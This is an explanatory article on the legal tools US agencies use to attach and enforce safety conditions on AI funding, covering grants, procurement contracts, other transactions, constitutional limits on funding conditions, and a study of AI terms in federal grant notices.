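# Enforcing safety conditions attached to government funding of AI development

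## How governments fund AI work, and what a safety condition is

Governments support the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by giving research money to universities, buying software from companies, paying firms to build prototypes, and sharing things they own, such as supercomputers and land. A government that pays for AI work can attach obligations to the money. A safety condition is an obligation that concerns safety, such as a requirement to test the system, keep it secure, limit what it does, or report what goes wrong. Writing a safety condition is fairly easy, but enforcing it takes legal authority, clear wording, someone to check compliance, and a penalty that holds up if the developer contests it.

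Most litigation over such conditions has taken place in the United States, so most of the vocabulary comes from American law. An *award* is any grant, contract or other agreement by which a government pays for or supports work.

### The forms of award

A 1978 statute, now chapter 63 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), sets two tests for whether an American agency must use a grant or a contract. The first is whether the government is acquiring something for its own direct benefit or use, or transferring something of value so that someone else can carry out a public purpose. The second is whether the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work.

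The statute calls for a grant when the purpose is public and the agency doesn't expect to take part in the work. A university team proposes a project, the agency pays, and the team largely decides how to do the research. The government-wide grant regulations (part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations) apply, along with the agency's own terms. Applicants find the restrictions in the notice of funding opportunity, which announces the grant and its selection criteria. There is little bargaining, and applicants mostly accept the restrictions or don't apply.

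A cooperative agreement has the same public purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved in the project. Its staff might help design experiments, or approve one stage before the next begins. This involvement is useful for safety because it puts staff close enough to the project to notice a problem. The rules are largely those for grants, and the terms are about as hard to negotiate.

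An agency uses a procurement contract to buy something. The agency specifies what it needs, the contractor delivers it, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, governs the deal. The statute also lets an agency use a procurement contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a particular case. It doesn't similarly let an agency use a grant for an ordinary purchase, so an agency that wants tighter control over a developer has some freedom to choose a contract over a grant, but agencies have much less freedom to choose a grant over a contract.

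Some agencies can also use an "other transaction", an agreement outside most procurement and grant rules. The agency and the recipient negotiate who directs the work and on what terms. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) traces the Pentagon's use of these agreements to 1989, when Congress gave the authority to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Legislation for fiscal year 2015 then allowed a prototype agreement to lead to a production award without a new competition. In fiscal year 2024 the Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) committed over $16 billion to prototypes through these agreements, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. That sum covers all technologies, not only AI.

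In-kind support can take several legal forms. By statute, a grant transfers "a thing of value", which according to the notes to the Code covers money, property and services. An agency can therefore give researchers computing time through a grant or a cooperative agreement, and the usual rules apply. The researchers direct their own work but normally have to accept the computer operator's terms of use. When the government provides land, the obligations go into a lease. An executive order of January 2025, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), directed three departments to offer federal sites to private builders of advanced data centres. As issued, it paired the leases with cybersecurity standards and clean-energy requirements. The builder runs the data centre and the government is the landlord. The government sets the main terms in the competition for the site, and any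 later bargaining is over the lease.

Loans, loan guarantees, insurance and subsidies fall outside the statutory definitions of grant and cooperative agreement. An agency that supports AI only in one of those ways needs another source of authority to impose terms.

### Buying off the shelf and negotiating

"Procurement contract" covers deals with very different amounts of room for a safety condition. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, set out the differences in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

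The government most often buys AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It buys what is already on the market, and Part 12 limits its ability to impose requirements beyond customary market terms. Negotiations start from the vendor's standard conditions, including its acceptable use policy. The agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want extra payment.

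Individual agencies have even less room to negotiate terms when they get AI through two other routes. Many get AI tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole enterprise agreement to change the AI terms. Others order from a schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer. They have little authority to change the terms GSA agreed to.

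Part 15 of the FAR lets an agency negotiate tailored terms on usage, data, transparency and governance, but it is slow. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that FAR contracts can take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). Other transactions avoid much of this procedure and let the parties set whatever terms they can agree on. In July 2025 the Pentagon used them for agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. This freedom favors the better negotiator, whether that is an agency seeking a testing regime or a developer seeking limits on the customer. GAO has warned that other transactions carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

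In one purchase covered by the same audit, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have missed their deadlines, so they used an existing one. That limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award. In another audited purchase, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An agency is unlikely to have written safety terms for a feature it never requested.

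GAO examined only 13 acquisitions in depth and does not claim that they represent the rest. But federal policy is pushing more purchases the same way. After executive orders in spring 2025, revised FAR text generally requires agencies to buy commercial products when possible and, in certain circumstances, to use the schedules and other government-wide contracts. An individual agency has the least say over the terms when it buys in these ways. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that this hurts both sides, because developers struggle to enforce special limits on the government and the government struggles to secure audit rights or safeguards for itself. She thinks the government's weakness is the more serious problem, and the FEMA case supports her view.

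### The parts of a safety condition

A safety condition that an agency can enforce has four parts: a duty, evidence, a checker and a consequence. Suppose an agency pays a company to develop a model that writes software. The duty might be to run a named set of tests before each new version goes into service, to see whether the model will help a user break into computer systems. The evidence is what the company must hand over by a stated date, such as the test results and the logs behind them. The checker is whoever reads this material and can question it, whether the agency's engineers, an outside laboratory or an auditor. The consequence is what the agency does if the tests are missing or the results are bad, such as holding back the next payment or ending the award.

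Many real terms have only some of these elements. "The contractor shall develop the system responsibly" imposes a vague duty, but nobody could say what evidence would show a breach. A requirement to file a test report includes a duty and evidence, but if no official has the training to read the report, the requirement has no checker in practice.

Federal guidance leaves much of this to each agency. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued a memorandum on buying AI in April 2025. According to GAO's summary, agencies should include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor, but they are only "encouraged" to test a product before and after they buy it. After the award, they should oversee the system "consistent with contract terms", so an agency that left testing out of the contract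 has little basis for requiring it later.

### Three kinds of term

Public argument about AI contracts often runs together three kinds of term that all seem to be about safety.

- A *safety condition* is a duty that the government places on the developer. The continued testing that FEMA could not obtain would have been one.
- A *usage restriction* is a limit that the developer places on the government. Anthropic asked for two in its dealings with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.
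- An *any-lawful-use term* lets the government use the system for every lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. OpenAI's published contract language has one: "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes".

The government enforces safety conditions by checking compliance and penalising breaches, while the developer has to enforce usage restrictions against a customer that may be using the system on classified work. An any-lawful-use term removes or overrides usage restrictions but does not affect testing duties, so a contract with such a term could require extensive safety testing or none.

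The Pentagon's terminology adds to the confusion. In its 2026 AI strategy, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon uses "responsible AI" to mean systems free of "ideological 'tuning'", with no usage-policy constraints beyond those in statute. Many people would expect the phrase to refer to testing and security.

How much an any-lawful-use term overrides depends on the rest of the agreement. OpenAI said that its deal preserved the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. Tillipman, reading the published excerpt for Washington Technology, found mostly references to existing law and no free-standing right for the company to forbid a lawful use. Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because a government that breaks the law then also breaches the agreement, and OpenAI says it could terminate for that. The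 company also says that it runs the models only on cloud infrastructure and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that monitor how people use the system. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, which provision takes precedence depends on contract language that OpenAI has not published.

### Why governments use funding, and how strong the lever is

In the European Union, the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they take public money. The United States has no equivalent. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026, and states were legislating in its absence, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The bill that has drawn the most attention, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to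 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor, whose party won majorities in both chambers in November, is rewriting the bill, but her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

An agency with a budget and the authority to make awards can add a condition to its next award without waiting for a general AI law. The condition can also have effects beyond that award, since a company that changes its product for a large customer may well sell the changed version to everyone. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* makes this point about the Pentagon, the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, whose contract requirements can become de facto rules outside the military.

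A funding condition binds only developers who take the money. A developer who dislikes the terms can decline the award and continue its work, leaving the agency no award terms to enforce. Some firms do avoid government work, and other transactions appeal to the Pentagon partly because they attract firms that would not otherwise choose to work with it. GAO (2025) notes that such firms had earlier told it about the complexity and cost of complying with terms that only the government uses. A safety condition that ordinary customers do not ask for is another such term.

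So the strength of the lever depends on how much developers want the money. Stanford HAI has estimated what the federal government spent on AI between 2013 and 2024:

| Form of award | Number of awards | Total, 2013–24 | In 2024 alone | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $5.05 billion | $304,000 |
| Procurement contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $0.69 billion | $150,000 |
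| Other transactions | 185 | $0.65 billion | $0.12 billion | about $1 million |

That is roughly $20.4 billion in twelve years. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* compares it with private AI investment in the United States, which was fourteen times as much in 2025 alone, at $285.9 billion.

Spending on data centres and equipment makes the gap look even wider. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a rate that would match the entire federal AI outlay of 2024 in under three days. The comparison is rough, since the years differ and not all of the capital spending is for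 AI, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Google is also one of the four companies with a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, which is about a tenth of one per cent of its planned capital spending for 2026.

Safety conditions on government funding might carry more weight if private money ran short, and there are some signs of strain. The Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that capital spending at five large technology companies exceeded the cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, for the first time since 2011. The shortfall was $14 billion, more than double what the government spent on AI in all of 2024, so federal awards at their present size would not cover it.

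Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts for 2013–24 across the European countries it tracks, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, the highest total. These figures leave out grants and often record a contract's maximum value instead of what the government paid, so they are not directly comparable with the American figures. China is the exception to the general picture. Government guidance funds there have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000, Quartz reported, while private investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion.

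Most of the American money also goes to the wrong recipients if the aim is to influence the most capable systems. More than three-quarters of federal AI grant money in 2024 came from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, which mainly fund academic and medical research. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of that year's notable AI models, according to Stanford figures cited by GAO. Companies deal with the government mainly through contracts and other transactions, which totalled much less than the grants, and about three-quarters of that smaller sum came from the Pentagon.

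Companies vary widely in how much they depend on government money. In an older survey of 111 AI firms, published in the National Contract Management Association's *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts*, half drew less than 30 per cent of their revenue from Pentagon contracts, while a quarter drew 70 per cent or more. A firm in that quarter can hardly refuse a condition the Pentagon insists on. Google could give up its agreement with little effect on its revenue, but losing the government as a customer can also unsettle private customers, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

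## Legal authority to attach a condition, and its limits

An official can put a safety condition into an award only if a law allows it. In the United States, that authority starts with Congress. The Constitution's Spending Clause lets Congress spend for the "general Welfare", and courts have long read this to include setting terms on the money. The power belongs to Congress alone unless it delegates some of it to the executive branch (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An agency that adds a term without a delegation exceeds its authority, even if the term is sensible.

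### Where the authority can come from

The most secure legal authority for a funding condition is the statute that provides the money. Congress can write the condition into that statute, and the condition can cover more than how the recipient spends the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) lists several conditions that the Supreme Court has upheld. For example, libraries that take federal money for internet access must install filtering software, and universities that take federal funds must give military recruiters the same campus access as other recruiters. A statute that required AI grantees to test their models would be a fairly ordinary use of the same power.

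Congress often leaves the terms to the agency, whose authority then depends largely on how Congress worded the delegation. For hospitals in the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can set the requirements that the Secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. Similar wording in an AI funding statute would give an official broad discretion.

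Vaguer statutory wording leads to lawsuits over which conditions an agency may attach. The statute for Byrne JAG, a Justice Department grant programme for state and local law enforcement, makes applicants certify that they will comply with "all other applicable Federal laws". For 2017 and 2018 grants, the Attorney General counted a law on sharing immigration information among these and made compliance with it a condition. Three federal appeals courts held that the phrase covered only laws about grant programmes, so he had no authority for the condition. A fourth, the Second Circuit, upheld it. The department dropped the condition before the Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement. Basing an AI testing duty on a similar phrase would be even harder, because no general federal law requires such testing.

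Congress can also set a condition in an appropriations rider, a provision added to a law that provides money for a period. In 2025 it did this for some Byrne JAG money, explicitly requiring compliance with the immigration law for eligibility. A rider is quicker to pass than a new grant programme because Congress has to pass spending laws anyway. But it normally governs only the money in that law, so a testing duty imposed this way could lapse when the money runs out.

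The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues government-wide grant guidance under its statutory power to set financial management policy for agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards*, the guidance also covers conditions that an agency imposes on a particular recipient, such as withholding permission to start the next phase until the recipient shows acceptable performance. This condition would suit an AI project in which each stage depends on test results from the previous one.

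In 2024 the Center for American Progress, in *The White House*, proposed using the guidance more ambitiously. It wanted OMB to have agencies weigh AI risks when they assess applicants, and to urge them to put risk-management terms in awards. The proposal covered only conditions that the funding statutes allow. OMB can tell agencies how to use the authority Congress has given them, but it can't expand that authority.

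On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a large rewrite of the Uniform Guidance for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would rename the guidance the "Uniform Grants Regulation". Ward & Berry's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grant Regulations* says the proposal would also remove any doubt that the provisions bind the whole government. An individual agency would then find it harder to ignore a government-wide AI term, though OMB would still need a statutory basis for that term.

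Contracts differ because Congress has given agencies a general power to buy what they need, so an official doesn't need a specific delegation of authority over AI safety. But an agency may include restrictive conditions "only to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs of the executive agency", unless another law authorises them. Prospective bidders can challenge a requirement that restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can make a requirement a standard clause for a whole class of contracts, but a statute must authorise that clause too.

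The last source of authority is an executive order under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. An order could put the same AI clause into contracts across the government without a vote in Congress, so it appeals to people who want quick action. Courts disagree more about this source than about the others.

### The vaccine mandate and the reach of the Procurement Act

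The Procurement Act lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out. Its stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying things. Presidents have relied on the Act to require contractors to meet wage and price standards, check new employees' immigration status, and provide paid sick leave.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, interprets this power broadly. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) it upheld the wage and price standards because they had a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, to economy and efficiency. In a 2003 case the court described its test as lenient and upheld an order despite the obvious argument that it might increase procurement costs.

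The litigation over Covid-19 vaccination for federal contractors showed how much the choice of legal test matters. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to include in most service contracts a clause requiring contractors to follow guidance from a workplace safety task force. The guidance called for vaccinating employees who worked on a covered contract and anyone who shared a workplace with them. The order extended to subcontractors at every tier and to renewals of existing contracts, but left out grants. Seven states sued, and a trade association for builders joined them.

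The challengers won a preliminary injunction, and the appeal led to the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). The majority focused on the words "carry out this subtitle". It read them to mean that the President may direct how agencies use the powers the Act gives them, but may not give them new ones. The judges therefore looked for a provision that let agencies set health standards for contractors' employees, and found none. The Act allows agencies to specify the function, performance or design of what they buy, but a vaccination rule for every contract, whatever the project, was a different sort of requirement.

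The majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic and political significance. It rejected the nexus test because the test turned the Act's statement of purpose into a grant of power. The judges acknowledged that the mandate might "stand up nicely" if the law required only a perceived link to efficiency, since vaccination could plausibly reduce lost workdays. One judge dissented in part. The court upheld the injunction but narrowed it, because the lower court had applied it to the whole country.

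The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2023 but vacated that decision after President Biden rescinded the order. The circuits also disagreed over an order that raised the minimum wage for contractors' employees to $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit accepted that order for seasonal recreation workers in 2024, under the lenient test. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it that November, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in February 2025.

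The Center for American Progress argued that an order on contractors' use of AI to manage their staff would do better in court than the vaccine mandate did. The Fifth Circuit had objected that the mandate governed the conduct of employees instead of the contractor itself. An AI rule would apply to the contractor, and quality control over its tools is closer to ordinary purchasing.

This is a good answer to the Fifth Circuit, but it doesn't address the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, which depended on whether the condition served the needs of the particular purchase. Even there, the government would have a strong case for requiring tests of the AI systems it buys, but an order to test everything its contractors make would have much the same problem as the vaccine mandate.

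### What the Institute for Law & AI concluded

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined what the government could do about the most capable models without new legislation. They thought officials were "reasonably likely" to use funding conditions in some form.

For contracts, they relied on the nexus test. Because the test is lenient, they expected courts to uphold an executive order that put safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts. They suggested a FAR clause that would bar a contractor from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until it had passed a safety review. This would amount to a licensing requirement for companies that take government money. The FAR already had a roughly similar clause for refrigerators and air conditioners, which required contractors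 to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals.

They found the President's authority less clear for grants and thought that conditions would probably come from legislation, although they noted that agencies often have substantial discretion in running grant programmes.

One proposal for reaching developers that refuse federal money is to forbid contractors and grantees from dealing with companies that don't follow the same rules. Its proponents called this "novel and aggressive" but thought it would probably survive in court.

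Some of the memo's premises have changed since July 2024. Its working example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which recipients of federal research money were to be required to follow a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The FAR's newer preference for commercial products also gives agencies less scope to use the kind of clause the memo described.

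According to *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price, 2025), the executive branch has since January 2025 claimed "unilateral, centralized authority" to condition, delay or cancel federal spending. The expectation that Congress would write the conditions for grants has therefore not held either. Courts have blocked some of the resulting conditions, so Bullock and colleagues' caution about the President's power over grants looks sound, though they didn't foresee how often the executive would test that power.

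The memo's confident prediction about contracts was open to question from the start, because its section on funding conditions cites the D.C. Circuit's lenient test but not the vaccine rulings, which were already two years old. The prediction is reasonable for a case in the D.C. Circuit but doubtful for one in the Eleventh.

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* also limits the proposal to reach companies that take no federal money. The Court held that a prisoner could not hold two prison officials personally liable under a law tied to their employer's federal funding, because the officials had never agreed to the condition. By the same logic, Congress could not use its spending power to fine an AI company that had signed nothing. *Landor* does not rule out the proposal, however, because Congress could still require a contractor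 that has agreed to the terms to avoid doing business with that company. Only the contractor could be liable for a breach.

### Limits on the condition itself

A properly authorized condition can still be unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, constitutional limits apply whether the condition appears in a statute, an executive order, a regulation or the award agreement.

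A recipient must have clear notice of what it is agreeing to. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared a funding condition to a contract and held that Congress must state it unambiguously. The statute's findings said that people with developmental disabilities had a right to appropriate treatment, but the Court treated this as a statement of policy, not a duty that states accepted with the money. The rule also protects private recipients. An AI statute that only declared that models "should be safe" would have the same defect.

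Recipients also need clear notice of the penalties. The usual remedy is action on the funding itself, such as ending the award or making the recipient ineligible for future ones. Courts won't readily assume that Congress meant to let private people sue for damages. Congress would have to write into the law that people harmed by a model can sue over a breached testing condition.

Officials will often want the statute to set a general duty and let the agency specify the tests. Courts disagree about whether this gives funding recipients enough notice. After Congress barred states from using pandemic aid to "directly or indirectly" offset tax cuts, the Treasury issued regulations explaining what the phrase meant. The Fifth Circuit held that regulations could not fix an ambiguous statute. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that regulations can sometimes fill gaps, but found nothing definite enough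 in this statute for the Treasury to clarify. The Sixth Circuit thought Congress had to be specific because the condition interfered with states' control over their own taxes. This disagreement matters for AI because test methods change faster than legislation. The safest option is for Congress to state the duty to test and the consequence of not testing, and for the agency to name the current tests in the funding notice.

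The government must notify a recipient of a condition before the recipient accepts the award. An agency that thinks of a new safety test halfway through a three-year grant has to get the recipient's agreement or wait for the next award. The May 2026 grant proposal would let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*). Under that rule, a grantee may accept a new term to keep its money, and it is uncertain whether a court would regard an amendment signed under that pressure as voluntary. OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026 and planned to apply it to new awards and amendments in 2027, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*.

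The condition must also relate to the purpose of the funding, a requirement that is usually easy to meet. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the drinking age affects road safety. The Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the spending, but lower courts have, mostly when an agency wrote the condition. In some of those cases, a breach could have cost the recipient all of its money from the agency, including money for unrelated programmes.

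Coercion is mainly a concern when the recipient is a state. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose 5 per cent of certain highway funds, less than half of one per cent of its budget, and the Court considered that mild encouragement. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found it unconstitutional to threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of most states' revenue.

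Courts have sometimes adapted the comparison for public institutions, so a state university with a large federally funded AI laboratory might try arguing coercion. A company that tried would probably fail. When private nursing homes challenged Medicare and Medicaid rules, a federal trial court reasoned that they had chosen to depend on the money. The Eighth Circuit seemed sympathetic to that view but didn't decide the issue. On the trial court's reasoning, even an AI firm that gets most of its revenue from the Pentagon could not claim unconstitutional coercion.

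Finally, the government may decide what speech it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded work. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed rules that kept abortion counselling out of federally funded family planning projects. Grantees could still provide it separately with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a condition that required groups receiving HIV/AIDS funding to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, because an organisation can't hold an opinion in its funded work and drop it everywhere else. The government had offered to let groups work with affiliates that didn't adopt the policy. The Court said this didn't solve the problem, because a group could express its own view through an affiliate "only at the price of evident hypocrisy".

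*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (Huberfeld and Lawrence 2026) argues that conditions written by the executive differ in constitutionally important ways from those set by Congress or under authority that Congress formally delegated, and that early court decisions have missed the distinction. Most of the Supreme Court cases on funding conditions concern what Congress may do, so they could offer less support than they seem to for a condition that the White House devised.

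### Three conditions put to the tests

The condition in the earlier example, testing the funded software-writing model for hacking risks before each release, is the easiest to defend. Under a contract, the testing is part of what the agency needs from the purchase, because it has to know whether the product is safe to use. Under a grant, the official still has to find a delegation in the statute, but a power to set technical or safety requirements would probably be enough. The condition is clearly connected to the funding, and a report on the funded work falls within the programme, as in *Rust*. The most likely faults are in the drafting, for instance if the award requires "adequate testing" and nobody explains what that means until a dispute arises.

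The agency might also want the same tests for every model the company makes, including those it develops with private money. If Congress imposed this condition by statute, it would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. Conditions can reach beyond the use of the funds, and *Dole* requires only a reasonable connection between the condition and the funded program. That connection could exist if the company reuses code or training methods across its models, or if the same staff secure all of them, so that a weakness in one exposes the funded model.

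If the condition comes from an executive order, the result could depend on the court. Judges who apply the nexus test could accept that a company with careful practices is a more dependable supplier. A federal trial court used similar reasoning to uphold the immigration-status checks. Judges who follow the Eleventh Circuit would ask why testing a consumer chatbot was necessary to buy a coding tool. The condition would be hardest to defend if an agency added it to a grant without clear statutory backing.

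Some versions of this condition would be harder to defend than others. After *Landor*, the agency would need the signature of any separate subsidiary it wanted to hold liable. A penalty that cancelled the company's unrelated awards could be challenged on relatedness. A ban on publishing untested models would raise a free-speech question that a requirement to test them probably wouldn't. Bullock and colleagues, discussing export controls, note that courts have sometimes protected source code as expression. They think the case for restricting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be stronger because people can't read them. Courts had not settled the point when Bullock and colleagues wrote.

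In the third example, the agency asks the company to declare publicly that it supports the government's AI policy. This condition should fail under *Alliance for Open Society*, even if Congress writes it clearly into the statute and the company has many other customers. The company would have to adopt the government's opinion as its own and could not confine that opinion to the funded project.

A condition is harder to judge if it regulates what the model says but not the company's own opinions. A government buying a model for its own staff can reasonably specify how the model should answer questions about public policy, since that describes the product. If the same clause covered the version the company sells to the public, the government would be using the contract to control speech it isn't paying for. Many commercial models are the same for every customer, so a court would have to decide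 whether a company that can't afford to build a separate government version has a real choice about what its public version says.

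## Safety conditions in research grants

An agency with the authority to set a safety condition can put it in the funding notice, the criteria for choosing recipients, the terms of the award, or special terms for one risky recipient. This choice affects who has to comply and what the agency can do if they don't. The agency has to choose early, because it can rarely add rules once the funding has begun.

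### Where a condition can go

Bateyko and Levy explain in *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) that federal notices of funding opportunity share a template with four required parts: the programme description, eligibility rules, review criteria and restrictions.

An eligibility rule excludes an applicant before the agency spends anything. For example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2023) bars local housing authorities from receiving a security grant if they have certain unresolved civil rights charges at the application deadline. An AI funder could similarly turn away a laboratory with an unresolved finding of poor security. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it only covers what applicants have already done.

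Making safety a review criterion gives applicants a reason to plan for it and lets reviewers compare the plans. But an applicant with a weak safety plan can make up the points elsewhere, and the winner's promises may not be binding unless the award incorporates them. Criteria can also leave out what the agency asked for. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology funded indoor maps made with lasers, it told applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn people in the building. The review criteria didn't repeat this requirement but included points for understanding the programme's goals, so applicants had to guess how much a laser safety plan was worth.

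A funding restriction bars the use of grant money for a particular purchase or activity. The agency can check invoices and refuse to cover a forbidden cost, but the recipient may be free to buy the same thing with other money.

Award terms suit duties that continue throughout the project, such as testing each new version of a model or reporting a security breach within a few days. They can also set specific dates for handing over evidence of compliance. A funding notice can do this only in general terms, because the agency writes it before seeing any proposals.

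Special conditions apply to a single recipient. The agency reviews the recipient's record of compliance and its ability to meet the project's goals. If it finds a problem, the grant regulations let it require extra reports, monitor the project more closely, or hold back the next phase. It must explain why it imposed the condition and how the recipient can have it removed. These powers mainly address the recipient's reliability, so a well-run laboratory that planned to train a dangerous model might not trigger them. An agency worried about the model itself would do better to write an ordinary award term.

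### What federal notices ask of AI projects

Bateyko and Levy, researchers at Cornell University, examined how often agencies use these options for AI. They collected 40,514 complete notices posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the federal government's website for grant announcements, leaving out those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched for 13 terms, including "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found at least one in 633 notices. They read these and discarded irrelevant ones, such as notices that mentioned AI only in a boilerplate appendix, which left 407.

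Of the 407 notices, 298 funded AI directly, mostly through research, education and the development of tools. The other 109 suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal. One HUD notice, for example, proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

Only nine programmes, about 2 per cent, had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Some required disclosure, such as a 2024 Department of Energy programme that asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. Others discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred recipients from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, though it allowed spellchecking. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution.

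Of the examples Bateyko and Levy describe, the closest to a safety condition comes from a 2018 programme of the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, for tools against human trafficking. Recipients had to hand over their AI prototypes at the end of the award for third-party auditing. This provides evidence and someone to check it, but the audit comes after the agency has paid for the work.

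Agencies may set so few conditions because they lack experts to assess AI projects. In one notice, the State Department restricted AI projects partly for this reason. An agency without such experts can ban AI fairly easily, but it would struggle to judge test results.

Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that a lack of conditions isn't always a failure, because AI may play too small a part in many projects to justify extra oversight. But they found 25 notices in areas such as law enforcement, education and healthcare, where the government's rules for its own AI would call for a closer look. One programme sought tools to predict whether people on probation or parole would reoffend.

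The study could have missed conditions in several ways. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are absent from the data, probably because they run their own sites. This is a large gap, since NSF and NIH's parent department provide most federal AI grant money. The search terms also left out older phrases such as "big data". Bateyko and Levy read the paragraphs where a search term appeared, and they counted a general rule, for example on data management, only if the agency said it applied to AI. The study also covered notices rather than signed awards, so it would miss a condition that an official added to a single grant.

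The count of nine programmes is therefore a minimum. The study is good evidence that the civilian agencies that post full notices rarely set AI conditions in them, but it offers little evidence about the largest funders of AI research.

### The housing cameras

HUD's security grants show what can happen when a funding notice omits a condition. The programme provides about $10 million a year, with a limit of $250,000 for each housing authority. *Eyes on the poor* (MacMillan 2023), a Washington Post article, reports that about 40 authorities said they had used the grants for new cameras. Roughly a quarter of those had systems with facial recognition, and six planned to use it.

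In Scott County, Virginia, the housing authority used a grant to install 80 cameras that searched for people it had barred from its properties. In Steubenville, Ohio, officials used footage of a man spitting in a hallway to help evict him. A HUD spokeswoman told MacMillan that the department had never intended the grants to help punish tenants for breaking their leases. But she said this use was "not a violation of the grant terms", so HUD had no breach to act on.

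On 21 April 2023 HUD added "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology" to the list of things the grants could not pay for. HUD acted after the Post had shown it the evidence but almost four weeks before the article appeared, although Bateyko and Levy describe the change as a response to backlash. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) wrote to HUD on 25 May, urging it to protect residents from these systems.

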